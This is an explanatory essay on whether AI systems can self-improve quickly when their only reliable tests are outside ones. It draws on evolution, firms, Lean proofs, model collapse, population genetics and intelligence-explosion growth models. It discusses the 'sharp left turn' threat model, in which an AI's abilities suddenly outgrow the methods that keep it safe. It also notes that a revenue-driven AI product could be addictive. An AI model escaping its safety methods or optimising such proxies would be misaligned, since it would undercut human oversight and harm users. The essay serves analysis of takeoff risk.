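The outside world never tests most decisions directly. A person makes thousands of choices a day, and hardly any of them affects how many children she has. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, offers an explanation of how such choices can still be good. It describes many systems as having two levels. The outer loop consists of outcomes such as death, bankruptcy or failure to reproduce, which are slow and damaging but can't be faked. These outcomes shape an inner learner, such as a brain or a company's management. The inner learner improves faster because it uses signals that arrive much more often, but those signals may be misleading.

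Gwern starts from a puzzle the economist Ronald Coase raised about firms. If markets are so good at allocating resources, why do companies run by command instead of internal markets? Gwern's answer is that a market tests proposals but doesn't produce them, so someone inside the company has to decide what to make and how. Managers do this with whatever planning methods they like, and judge the results by internal measures such as the number of daily users. Those measures can be wrong for years, but eventually the company has to make a profit or go bankrupt.

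Bankruptcy, however, reveals little about which decisions caused it. A company makes millions or billions of decisions and receives one bit of feedback on all of them, which is whether it survived. That bit doesn't show whether a failed company hired the wrong accountant, spent too little on research or put its headquarters in the wrong city. Suppose one decision raises the chance of survival from 50% to 50.1%. Detecting that reliably from survival alone would require comparing about four million firms that made the decision with four million that didn't. Researchers call the task of working out how much each decision contributed to an outcome the credit assignment problem.

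Gwern illustrates it with computer programs that learn to play games. The crudest method copies evolution. It scores many slightly different programs and moves towards the better ones, without working out which decisions mattered. A somewhat better method adjusts individual moves. In an example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a program plays 100 games of Pong with 200 decisions each and wins 12. It then makes all 2,400 decisions from the games it won a little more likely, and all 17,600 from the games it lost a little less likely. Many of these adjustments are mistakes, since even a perfect shot becomes less likely if the game was lost. But good shots make winning more likely, so the mistakes average out over enough games. Karpathy's program played about 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent, and the evolutionary method typically needs 3 to 10 times as much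 play.

A method called PILCO learns a model of its environment, which lets it trace each result back to the actions that caused it. As a result, it can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to do so in 10,000. But it needs so much computation that it works only on simple problems.

Google DeepMind combined the two levels in 2018 to train agents for a team game of capture the flag. Within each match, agents learned quickly from points for events such as capturing a flag. After each set of matches, the system replaced losing agents in a population of 30 with mutated copies of winning ones. The mutations could also change how many points an agent gave itself for each event. The system would soon replace an agent that collected points while its team lost, along with that agent's scoring system.

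The human brain is Gwern's most impressive example of an inner learner. Without natural selection acting on it as it works, it plans for events decades away, including some that happen only once in a lifetime. Pain is one of the signals that direct it toward survival, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. Still, an inner learner can stray far from what natural selection favors. A taste for sugar helped people find ripe fruit but now contributes to overeating.

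The outer loop is also weaker than it looks. Companies vary and some fail, but the good ones can't copy themselves faithfully, so Gwern thinks that an average company today is little more efficient than one 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology. He is also sceptical that traditional cultures carry much hidden wisdom. Farming practices tended to be reasonably good because failed harvests quickly and clearly exposed bad ones. Traditional remedies mostly didn't work, yet people used them for centuries, because patients often recover anyway and bad medicine rarely wipes out a whole culture. Outside tests therefore lead to improvement only if they happen often enough, their results depend on the thing that changed, and whatever passes can be copied faithfully. AI systems meet at least the last condition, since software can be copied perfectly.

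### Whether nature can be fooled

The physicist Richard Feynman ended his 1986 analysis of the Challenger space shuttle disaster by remarking that "nature cannot be fooled", but biology has some apparent counterexamples.

Many hoverflies are harmless but striped like wasps, and birds often avoid them. In Gwern's terms, the bird's brain is an inner learner that uses stripes as a proxy for danger. If a harmless insect gives a bird 1 unit of food and a sting does as much harm as losing 4, avoiding stripes is better only while more than one striped insect in five can sting. Once mimics become too common, birds do better by attacking them, because the number of descendants a bird leaves depends on the food and stings it actually gets. In 2001 David Pfennig and colleagues put out artificial snakes in the southern United States, some with rings like those of the venomous coral snake. Predators avoided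 the ringed ones only in places where real coral snakes lived.

Selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread without benefiting the organism, come closer to cheating that process. They often do so by interfering with inheritance. House mice sometimes carry a set of linked genes called the t haplotype. Male carriers pass it to around 90% of their offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables sperm that lack it. Females pass it on at the normal rate. While it is rare, each copy leaves on average 1.4 times as many copies as an ordinary gene would, so it can spread even if its carriers have a quarter fewer offspring. Here the thing being tested partly determines the result, because the mechanism that distributes genes is itself a product of genes. This harms other genes in the same animal, and selection favours any of them that suppress it.

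Selection can also favour traits that destroy the population. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, its cells cooperate to form spores, and many die in the process. Some mutants, called cheats, contribute less than their share but produce more than their share of spores when mixed with normal cells. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed several cheats with normal bacteria over repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheats persisted with little harm to the population, some died out, and some drove the population extinct.

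What selection improves depends on whether it acts on individuals or groups. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred hens for egg production by selecting whole cages rather than the best individual layers, which might succeed by bullying their cagemates. Within a few generations, annual deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9%.

So Feynman's remark holds in a narrow sense, because an organism can't fake having descendants. But a trait can spread widely and still be bad for the organism or the species, so even a result that nobody can fake may be a poor proxy for what one wants. An AI company that used revenue as its test would have the same problem, because an addictive product can earn as much as a useful one.

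### The closed-loop objection

The case against an AI explosion based on outside tests runs as follows:

1. Evolution and science received new information from the world at every step.
2. An AI system that writes its own training data and grades its own work receives none.
3. A system that receives no new information can't keep getting better.
4. So such a system stalls, and the precedents give no reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

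The first premise is nearly true. The environment tests every generation of organisms, but scientists sometimes make great progress without new data. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of planetary orbits mainly from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave an early version of the third premise in *Thinkism* (2008). He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours and orders the parts for advanced nanotechnology the same day. "Thinkism" was his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argued that no mind could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, or design a working fusion reactor by thinking about past experiments. Even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.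 Someone has to run the experiments, and many take as long as a cell takes to grow.

Kelly's argument assumes that the answers aren't in the existing data, but for protein folding they largely were. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, after training on roughly 170,000 structures that researchers had measured over several decades. Those experiments were indispensable, but nobody had to run new ones. Kelly is probably right about ageing, where the key measurements don't exist yet. It's hard to know in advance how much a smarter reader could learn from existing data.

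*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It starts from the limit that nothing a learner computes from its observations and background knowledge can contain more information about an unknown mechanism than those inputs did. But a learner with limited time may not have used all the information it has. Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers contains a single 1, at an unknown position, and the rest are zeros. The full list gives the position, which is 10 bits of information, but a learner who has checked only half of the list has 5.5 bits on average. Checking the rest supplies the other 4.5 without any new data. The third premise is therefore true only in the long run, and a system that starts with most of the internet may have a great deal left to work out.

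Zenil and colleagues then ask what happens if a model trains its successor only on its own output. Let Q be the probability distribution over texts that the model produces and R the one its successor learns. The successor's expected loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is fixed, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. An actual successor can differ from Q through sampling errors, but nothing makes those errors improvements. If each generation simply adopts the frequencies in N samples from the one before, its diversity (the chance that two random samples differ) falls by an average fraction of 1/N per generation. Genetic drift removes variation from a population of N gene copies at the same rate.

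Next they add an outside signal. In generation t, a share α of the training distribution comes from a fixed outside source P and the remainder from the current model. The gap between the model and P shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, so what is left after many generations is the product of all these factors. One might expect the model to drift away from P unless α stays above some minimum, but Zenil and colleagues show that this isn't so. What matters is whether the shares add up to infinity:

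- If α = 1/(t + 2), the share shrinks towards zero, but the sum is infinite. After 99 generations 1% of the original gap remains, and eventually none does.
- If α = 1/(t + 2)², the sum is finite, and half of the original gap remains for ever.

This result relies on the favourable assumptions that the outside source stays fixed, each successor learns its training mixture perfectly, and sampling noise becomes negligible. Under the first schedule, (t + 2)² samples in generation t are enough to make the noise negligible. Of these, t + 2 come from outside, so the number of outside samples grows with each generation even as their share shrinks towards zero. The model also only gets closer to P, so if P is human writing, the model can at best write as well as humans do.

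Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs a criterion that the model's own output doesn't determine. This criterion needn't come from people. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won. But a chess score measures only skill at chess. A system meant to improve at everything would also have to improve its own tests, and the more tests it makes itself, the easier it becomes to mistake its agreement with itself for being right.

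### Checks inside the computer

The second premise is the most vulnerable, because some tests inside a data centre are not self-grading. A program called Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, however confident its author is. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, working with the company's AI model Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people online soon confirmed that the proof passed Lean's check, although mathematicians were only starting to understand it. Anthropic later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, but that is far easier than reading the proof.

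Lean can show that a theorem is true, but it can't show that a new training method will produce a more capable model, which is what a Gödel machine would need. To find that out, researchers run an experiment in which they train two models and compare them. The result is as empirical as any in chemistry, and a language model's confidence that its successor will learn faster doesn't affect it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers future systems that could run this whole cycle themselves, from choosing the research question to testing the result. They would get new information from every experiment, so the second premise wouldn't apply to them.

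The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has developed this point the most. He had doubts in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he wrote that if a learner with humanlike abilities were close, the labs' approach of training on verifiable outcomes was "doomed". By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Models have become very good at well-scoped problems because they are persistent and can connect ideas from many fields. Patel concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence they can ask deep new questions, but notes that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

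Patel thinks the limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a new concept can be worth more to them than many settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and Patel thinks they have needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. He cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of an advance that needed someone to connect existing ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel writes that AI has overtaken the best humans within a few years in every domain where answers can be checked and models can practise thousands of times, and that AI research has "those same verifiable properties".

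Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define a measure that can't be gamed, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. The main one is how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Others include how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He added that improvements on one task tend to carry over to others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models now help in many other fields.

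The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a proof that passes Lean is correct, whereas a training recipe that does better on a test may be better in general, better only on that test, or lucky. Training runs are also noisy and expensive. AI research is an experimental science with unusually convenient experiments, and replication projects have found that experimental scientists get a lot wrong. Predicting unseen text is an external test, but it rewards agreement with what people have written. Marcus (2026) notes in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's mathematical results might be a step towards general intelligence, or might come from clever use of Lean and synthetic data and have no relevance to anything that can't be checked that way. He thinks OpenAI has published too little about its methods for anyone to tell.

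### What the data centre lacks

Even if an AI system could rapidly improve at AI research, it might not become good at everything else. Reed argues that models get good at what they practise, and that for most tasks there is nothing to practise on. Programmers left a vast record of actual programs, but the record of negotiating, managing and fighting wars is mostly commentary. Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He finds, for example, that the model Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion without being great at playing it.

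Better learning algorithms might help, since humans learn from far less data than models do. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks they will, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, so efficient learning is possible. Davidson argues that if an AI could quickly pick up law, a video game and drug discovery, it would probably have found a general method of learning, and a small amount of real-world data would be enough to confirm that the method works elsewhere. But the teenager had already spent sixteen years in the physical world with a brain that natural selection had tested there for millions of years. Reed makes the related point that researchers need a varied set of real problems to find out which of two algorithms is better at learning in general, and that evolution had such a set.

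Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because a system can't simulate a task accurately before understanding it. Some information doesn't exist anywhere until people act, such as whether customers will buy a product at a given price. This idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices convey knowledge that no central planner could collect. Likewise, however cleverly Gwern's firms plan internally, they still find out from their customers whether the plan was any good.

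Reports from AI companies also suggest a gap between passing a mechanical check and working in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them. He compares forecasts based on such benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. He finds that the real research tasks models can complete are much shorter than the forecasts implied, and that at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly than forecast from June to October 2026. Those tasks were research inside AI companies, where Patel's case ought to be strongest. Naam's figures show that models can do less than the benchmarks suggest, but they don't show that models have stopped improving.

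The closed-loop objection mostly fails for AI research, since an automated laboratory can test its ideas by training models. It is stronger for abilities that no program can check, unless Davidson is right that a general learning algorithm would need very little outside data. AI systems also don't have to stay closed. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system can work without human help and still read instruments, run physical experiments and submit its ideas to independent checks. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. He expects the next phase of progress to be "a grind of deployment, customer discovery, and real-world data collection".

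## How slowly the precedents improved, and whether slowness carries over

Improvement takes time even with a reliable outside test. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to humans, and modern experimental science is about four centuries old. Critics of the argument from precedent expect an AI system that improves by testing to be slow as well. Whether they are right depends on why the precedents were slow. Population geneticists have identified several limits on the speed of selection, and most of them come from features of animals and genes that software lacks.

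### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 Haldane asked how quickly selection could replace one version of a gene with another throughout a species. For the new version to take over, carriers of the old one must die early or leave fewer offspring. Suppose the new version makes up a share p of all copies, and the old one reduces its carriers' reproduction by a fraction s. In a species with one copy of each gene, selection then removes about s(1 − p) of the population in each generation, while p rises by s·p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives a loss of 1/p for each unit of increase in p. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ until the new version has taken over gives

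total loss = ln(1/p₀)

in multiples of the population size. The selection coefficient has cancelled out, because stronger selection removes more animals per generation but finishes sooner.

If the new version starts as one copy in 20,000, the total number of deaths from selection is about 10 times the population. In a diploid species where each copy of the gene has the same effect, it is about 20 times, and more if the new version is recessive. Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. He assumed that a species could lose about 10% of each generation to this selection, so each replacement would take 30/0.1, or about 300, generations.

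This estimate assumes that the population stays about the same size, that the new version starts out rare because it was harmful until the environment changed, and that losses add up gene by gene, so two replacements at once cause twice the losses of one. The 10% is a guess about how many offspring a species can spare. Haldane expected that his conclusions would need drastic revision.

At his rate, the human lineage could have made only about 1,000 replacements since it separated from the chimpanzee lineage some six million years ago, assuming 20-year generations. In 1968 Kimura estimated that mammals had been replacing about one DNA letter every two years. This high rate was another of his reasons for proposing the neutral theory, since neutral changes spread without selective deaths.

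The weakest assumption is that losses add up gene by gene. In the same year, the biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that animals often compete for a limited number of places, and those with more good genes tend to win. A single death can then remove copies of many bad genes. In the simulation by Matheson and colleagues described earlier, a beneficial mutation became fixed about every 31 generations, roughly ten times Haldane's rate.

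### One bit per generation, or thousands

Another way to measure the speed of selection is to count the information it adds to a gene pool. In 1961 Kimura proposed that when a version of a gene spreads from a share p of the population to all of it, the species gains log₂(1/p) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A version that starts at 1 in 1,024 must double its share ten times to reach the whole population, so the species gains ten bits.

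Suppose every individual has two offspring and one of them survives. A version of a gene can then at most double its share in a generation, a gain of one bit. In an asexual species the whole genome passes on as a unit, so one bit is roughly the limit for all the genes together. More offspring raise the limit only slowly. With eight offspring and one survivor, it is three bits.

With sexual reproduction, good versions of many genes can spread at the same time. In *Why have sex?* (2002), the physicist David MacKay modelled a genome as a list of G letters, each good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good ones. Each child of a sexual couple takes each letter at random from one parent or the other. The population produces twice as many children as it has room for, and the fitter half survive.

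With G = 1,000 and half the letters good at the start, two average parents have 500 good letters each, and so does their average child, but the children vary with a standard deviation of about 11. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 9 letters, or about 10 including the variation among the parents. Because a random genome has half its letters right, each extra good letter is worth about two bits, so the population gains about 20 bits this generation. Later generations gain less as the variation runs out. The whole population becomes perfect after about 80 generations, having gained 1,000 bits, an average of 12.5 per generation.

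Without sex, all variation comes from mutation, and once most letters are good, most mutations are harmful. The asexual population needs about 1,000 generations if its mutation rate is ideal at every stage, and about 2,000 if the rate stays fixed at one mutation per four genomes.

The variation among children grows with √G, and so does the speed of improvement. For G = 100 million, the formula gives about 25,000 generations with sex and at least 100 million without. At 20 years per generation, that is about half a million years with sex and at least two billion without. The population also has to be large, or some good letters disappear by chance. According to work that MacKay cites, the safe size is around √G·(log G)², or about three million individuals for this genome, using natural logarithms.

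MacKay's result contradicts Robert Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, which put the typical rate at a small fraction of a bit per generation, with or without sex. MacKay traces the difference to how the two models treat competition. In Worden's model, an animal's genes determine its chances of having offspring, and crowding reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion. In MacKay's, an animal's chances depend on how it compares with its rivals.

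Worden replied that MacKay's model was irrelevant to real organisms because it treats fitness as a simple sum over genes. MacKay had partly anticipated this objection by running simulations in which letters counted in pairs, and a pair scored only if its two letters differed. Sexual populations did worse than asexual ones at first, because recombination kept breaking up good pairs, but they ended up fitter because they were better at removing mutations. Pairwise interactions are still mild compared with those in a cell, where one missing protein can make a dozen others useless.

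Yudkowsky brought the dispute to people interested in AI with *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He argued that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation, and that selection has to use most of its power to repair copying errors. Since mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation, he reasoned that selection could maintain only about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. After readers pointed him to MacKay's work, he wrote a simulation to check. MacKay's theory implied that the amount of information a gene pool could maintain would grow with the square root of genome size. It did not in the simulation, but Yudkowsky later conceded that his simulations hadn't supported his own argument either.

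One bit per generation is therefore a reasonable limit for asexual species but not for sexual ones in general. MacKay's square-root rate is better read as what sex can achieve when genes contribute independently to fitness. At one bit per generation, the human lineage would have gained about 300,000 bits since it separated from the chimpanzee lineage, about as much as a text file of 6,000 words holds. If MacKay's rate applied, selection could have rewritten the whole functional genome several times over, so something else, such as the supply of useful mutations, must have limited the pace.

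### How long it takes to find something new

In MacKay's model, every good letter raises fitness. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied how long evolution takes to discover a new function when fitness does not rise letter by letter. They modeled an asexual population searching DNA sequences of length L. Any sequence close enough to an ideal one performs the function. All the others are equally useless, so the population drifts at random until it reaches one that works.

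Random drift tends to move a sequence away from a small target. Let x be the share of positions that differ from the ideal sequence. A mutation falls on an incorrect position with probability x, and corrects it one time in three, because there are three other letters it could change to. It falls on a correct position with probability 1 − x, and always makes it incorrect. Improvement and damage are equally likely when x/3 = 1 − x, which gives x = 3/4. A sequence with a smaller share of errors than that tends to acquire more.

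As a result, the time to find the function depends sharply on how much error it tolerates. If a sequence can be wrong in three quarters of its positions and still work, the search takes polynomial time, but if the tolerance is any lower, the expected time grows exponentially with the sequence length L. Suppose L is 1,000, about the length of a bacterial gene, and a sequence works if half its positions are right. Only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴ works, and making the gene 100 letters longer makes working sequences nearly two million times rarer. Bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began.

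Chatterjee and colleagues show that several obvious remedies don't help enough. A billion independent searches shorten the wait by a factor of about a billion, and recombination shortens it by a factor at most proportional to the sequence length L. Both gains are small compared with a wait that grows exponentially with L. Scattering many targets at random among the sequences can still leave the time exponential. Starting close to the target doesn't make the average search short either. If a sequence of 1,000 letters has three errors, the next mutation has a 0.1% chance of correcting one and a 99.7% chance of adding another, so most searches move away from the target.

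The remedy that works is to start close to the target again and again, which is called a regeneration process. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, one copy can keep doing its job while the other is free to change. Suppose duplication keeps producing sequences that are three mutations away from a useful new function. The chance that the next three mutations are exactly the right ones is 3/3,000 × 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or about one in 4.5 billion, so a few billion duplicates are enough. Doubling the length of the gene multiplies the number needed by only eight. The time needed to find the new function therefore grows polynomially with the gene's length, although almost every individual search still fails.

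This explains why evolution mostly modifies things that already work. It may also understate the chance of success when starting from nothing, since some functions could be common among random sequences. For example, David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated a new ribozyme (an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction) from a large pool of random RNA.

An AI developer can easily get regeneration by saving a copy of the current system and starting every experiment from it. But a system that changes its own code at random would still need rewards for intermediate progress, as the programs in Avida did, to find an improvement that takes many changes.

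### Which parts of the slowness an AI system would inherit

Biological evolution and experimental science improved slowly because each round of testing took a long time, each trial revealed little, and some results had to wait for events in the outside world. Some of these causes would slow an AI system much more than others.

| | Evolution | Experimental science | AI system testing changes to itself |
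|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a round | About 20 minutes in fast-growing bacteria, 20 years or more in humans | Hours to decades | Seconds for some software changes, months for a large new model |
| Information from a trial | How many offspring an organism left | Measurements that researchers can interpret | Measurements, plus a full record of what happened inside the computer |
| Waiting for the world | Organisms have to live out their lives | Often, as when cells have to grow | Little for programming, much for medicine |

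An AI system's clearest advantage over natural selection is the information it gets from each trial. Training a neural network uses calculus to work out how each of its billions of parameters should change, and an automated researcher can also read the logs of a failed run to find out what went wrong.

Researchers can also test many changes at once in different combinations, as sexual reproduction does with genes. Suppose they have ten possible changes to a training recipe, and measuring the effect of one takes 40 runs with it and 40 without. Testing the changes one at a time against a shared baseline takes 440 runs. If every run instead includes half of the changes in a balanced arrangement, each change is present in 40 runs and absent from 40, so 80 runs are enough to measure all ten. Statisticians call this a factorial design. It works best when the effects roughly add up, an assumption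 that Worden objected to in MacKay's model.

### How culture got around the genetic limit

Human culture has been the most dramatic exception so far to evolution's slowness. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) estimated the size of this speed-up while criticising a prediction about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond what its training built in, while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect it often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

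Pope explains that jump by a bottleneck between generations. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn disappears when they die, and only small changes in gene frequencies reach the next generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, a single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

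The estimate assumes that a brain update achieves at least as much as one generation of selection, which Pope thinks likely but doesn't measure. If a sexual population gains 10,000 bits per generation, as in MacKay's model of a large genome, and a brain update gains one bit, the advantage falls from 100,000 to about 10. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one brain, while a culture draws on millions. The fraction that survives is also a guess, although Pope intended it to be conservative. Culture is certainly faster than genetic evolution, as the last thousand years show, but the figure of 100,000 is only an illustration.

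Pope concludes that AI development can't repeat the jump because it has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and use smaller ones to tune the process, rather than building millions of learners, letting each one learn for decades and then deleting them all. Pope allows that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, for example if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect useful new training data in very quick cycles, but he expects it to be less abrupt.

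This argument also weakens the claim that AI must be slow because evolution was, since software doesn't die and take its knowledge with it. But there may be more left to gain than Pope allows. A language model can learn a lot during a long task, and most of it is lost when the session ends unless someone saves notes or trains on the record. A reliable way to keep that learning would remove a bottleneck similar to the one culture removed, though nobody knows how large the gain would be.

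### Thinking a million times faster

Yudkowsky has used a thought experiment to show how little human timescales constrain a machine. A mind that thought exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours.

He cautions that the outside world wouldn't speed up with them. If such a mind needed the result of a chemical reaction that takes a day, the wait would feel like 2,700 years. The overall speedup depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster reduces the nine months to about 24 seconds, but the project still takes a month, so it is only ten times faster overall.

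That calculation probably understates the gain, because a faster thinker would organise the project differently. It could prepare hundreds of experiments to run side by side, or spend a subjective century looking for an experiment that would settle the question in an hour. Some waiting would remain, and it would matter more if each improvement had to wait for the one before.

### Growth and the time around the loop

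Many models of an intelligence explosion ignore the delay between one improvement and the next. The growth equation dA/dt = c·A^φ, for example, treats progress as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design, build and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it largely determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level.

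Capability can't become infinite in finite time if the generation time is fixed. Let φ = 2, c = 1 per year and A = 2 at the start. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after six months. Suppose instead that gains arrive only once a year, and each year's gain is A². Capability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after four years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

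To reach an asymptote, infinitely many loops have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must approach zero, and quickly enough. If successive loops take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all finish within one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. Forethought summarises this in a theorem that has two conditions:

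- the generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total;
- capability grows without limit as the number of loops increases.

Growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when both conditions hold. The second is easy to meet, since adding the same fixed amount in every loop satisfies it. The first is harder, and no amount of improvement per loop can make up for failing it. If loops never became shorter than, say, an hour, there would be no asymptote even if the system's capability grew enormously with every loop.

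In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case where both conditions hold. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they can double in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years, unless some step in making a faster computer takes a minimum time.

### Experiments with a minimum duration

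If each loop in Solomonoff's example takes some minimum time, the outcome depends heavily on how long that minimum is. The table assumes that every loop still doubles the speed and that nothing else limits it.

| Shortest possible loop | Speed after five years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| One year | 16 times |
| Three months | 512 times |
| One week | about 10¹⁸ times |
| No minimum | infinite after four years |

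A minimum experiment time of a week rules out an asymptote, but growth could still be so fast that some other limit, such as the physics of chips, would certainly slow it. A minimum of a year allows roughly one doubling a year, about the pace at which some technologies already improve. Slow experiments therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion in the loose sense, but they limit how fast it can be.

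The minimum time needed to make an improvement in AI varies enormously. Forethought estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to design a better way of training a large model, and seconds to redesign the software around an existing one. The fastest improvements affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so overall progress may not match their speed. An agent that keeps rewriting the software around itself without changing its model probably runs out of improvements quickly.

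Forethought therefore considers it plausible that progress will start out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as automation shortens the loops, settle into a faster exponential when the loops can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The faster exponential phase could still be dangerous. Even if automation only sped up research tenfold, the world would see ten years of AI progress every year. The paper suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

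Researchers can sometimes get around a minimum duration by substituting a quicker test. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. A small model that trains in a day can stand in for a large one that takes months. But some changes that help small models don't help large ones, so researchers still need a full-length run from time to time, and how often they need one determines the actual length of the loop.

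Biological experiments are harder to speed up. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so an experiment that measures whether a drug extends its life takes about that long. If each new drug depended on the results of the previous experiment, ten rounds would take 20 to 30 years however clever the experimenters were. Testing thousands of drugs in each round would make the rounds more valuable but no shorter. A blood test that reliably predicted lifespan would shorten them, but finding one would require following some mice until they died.

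## How many trials were wasted, and what survival hides

Evolution took billions of years and used up an enormous number of organisms. Researchers estimate that about 10³⁰ cells are alive today and that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ have ever lived, as one of them explains in Live Science's *More than duodecillion cells have existed on Earth in its history*. They worked out how much carbon living things have taken up since life began, partly from oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits, and converted that into a number of cells using today's ratio of carbon uptake to cells.

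Even so many cells could have tried only a sliver of the possible genes. DNA has four letters, so 10⁴⁰ cells would be just enough to try every sequence of 66 letters once, and a typical bacterial gene has about 1,000. Most of the cells were also exact copies of their parents and tested nothing new. The computer scientist Eric Baum argued from a rough count of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures that evolution can't have worked by brute force, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

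### The cost of rerunning evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model that could raise world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. One of her six approaches, the evolution anchor, assumes that AI developers are no more efficient than natural selection and have to repeat the work of every animal brain since the first neurons. She counts the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers:

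1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. For most of that time, human ancestors were tiny. She takes the nematode worm as typical, at about 10,000 FLOP per second. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.
3. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, so she assumes a population of 10²¹.
4. Together they perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
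5. Over the whole period, that makes 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

As a check, today's roughly seven billion humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second in total. That is close to the nematodes' total, but the human population was far smaller until recently.

The total computation depends heavily on what a simulation has to include. Shulman and Bostrom estimate from insects that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP per second, simulating all of them for a billion years takes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Their estimates span 13 orders of magnitude, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects other critics' figures, including some for simulating the animals' environment, which evolution didn't need to simulate.

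| Change to the calculation | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Lowest or highest count of nematodes | 10⁴⁰ or 10⁴² |
| 10²⁵ neurons at 1,000 FLOP per second each, for a billion years | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
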